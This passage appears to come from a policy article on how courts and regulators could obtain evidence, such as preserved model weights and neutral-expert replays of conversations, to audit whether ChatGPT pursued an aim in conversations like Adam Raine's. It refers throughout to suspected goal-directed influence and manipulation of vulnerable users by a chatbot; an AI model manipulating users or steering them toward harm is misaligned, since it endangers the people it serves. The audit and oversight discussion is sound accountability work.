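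The trials could still produce useful evidence. A jury weighing a design's risks against its benefits considers whether a safer design was feasible, so the plaintiffs' expert might send Adam's messages to a version of ChatGPT with different instructions and compare the replies. This would be close to the replay experiment, but the expert would be testing whether the replies became safer, not whether ChatGPT had an aim.

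### What a court could add

Judges already have the powers an audit would need. Federal and California rules let a party test or sample another party's electronic records as well as copy them, so the plaintiffs have grounds to ask for a replay. The judge would have to find the replay relevant to a claim or defence and worth the cost. Relevance should be easier to show where OpenAI blames the user, because rerunning the conversation with a different user message would help show how much the user's own words contributed.

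A court or regulator could first order the company to preserve the weights of every snapshot that the user talked to, along with the system prompts and the software that ran the snapshots. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Keeping these files is a trivial burden compared with keeping the deleted chats of hundreds of millions of people, and it raises no privacy problem.

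A judge can also appoint a neutral expert who reports to the court. Courts rarely do this, partly because they expect the parties' own experts to expose each other's mistakes. But many of the choices that determine a replay's result, such as which turns to test and what counts as persistence, come before anyone sees any data. A neutral expert could have both sides agree to those choices in writing, then run the replays on OpenAI's computers while an expert for each side watched. OpenAI has already let opposing experts inspect its training data under similar controls in the copyright cases.

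If a party then relied on the expert's report in a motion about the merits, a federal court would seal the report only for "compelling reasons". California's state courts similarly presume that such records are open. The public could probably read the rates and the method even if the conversations stayed sealed. The judge should decide what will be public before the work begins, because a company will argue harder for secrecy once it knows the results.

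### What regulators can obtain

Regulators can demand information without waiting for an injured user to sue, and they can ask about all users' conversations. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how their chatbots produce replies, and how they test for harm. The answers may help auditors choose which goals to test for. But the FTC used its power to study an industry, and such studies can be slow. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

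The European Union has the strongest technical power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or by other means, including the source code. The Commission could in principle run replays, but only to check that a developer complied with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for these models counts harmful manipulation as such a risk, but mainly covers manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act.

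A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT's search feature has more European users than the law's threshold of 45 million a month. However, the duty to share data begins only once the European Commission formally designates a service, and a designation might cover search but not private conversations.

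US states have mostly chosen to require reports from companies. From July 2027, a California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. If the law covers ChatGPT, which is debatable, the public will get an official count of referrals like the one OpenAI's lawyers gave for Adam Raine. It will have the same weakness, because it is a total rather than a rate.

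State attorneys general can learn more by suing. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Each suit allows for discovery, and a state may be less willing than a bereaved family to accept a settlement that keeps the records secret.

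| Body | What it can obtain | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Written answers and documents from companies | A report, without trade secrets or confidential business information |
| European Commission | Documents and access to the model | Its findings, subject to confidentiality rules |
| Researchers approved under the Digital Services Act | Data from designated services | Their results, which they must make freely available |
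| California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly referral counts and descriptions of safety procedures | The data, on its website |
| State attorneys general | Documents, through investigations or discovery | What they file in court, unless a judge seals it |
| British Columbia's privacy commissioner | Records of how a company used personal information | Investigation reports |

The last of these may come closest to addressing goal-directed influence. Infobae reports that in September 2026 the commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over records of Van Rootselaar's interactions with ChatGPT, while investigating how the system used personal data to generate its replies. A full response to the order would describe much of the context missing from the published logs. The investigation concerns privacy and may never consider whether ChatGPT had an aim, but an auditor studying that question would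 need the same records.
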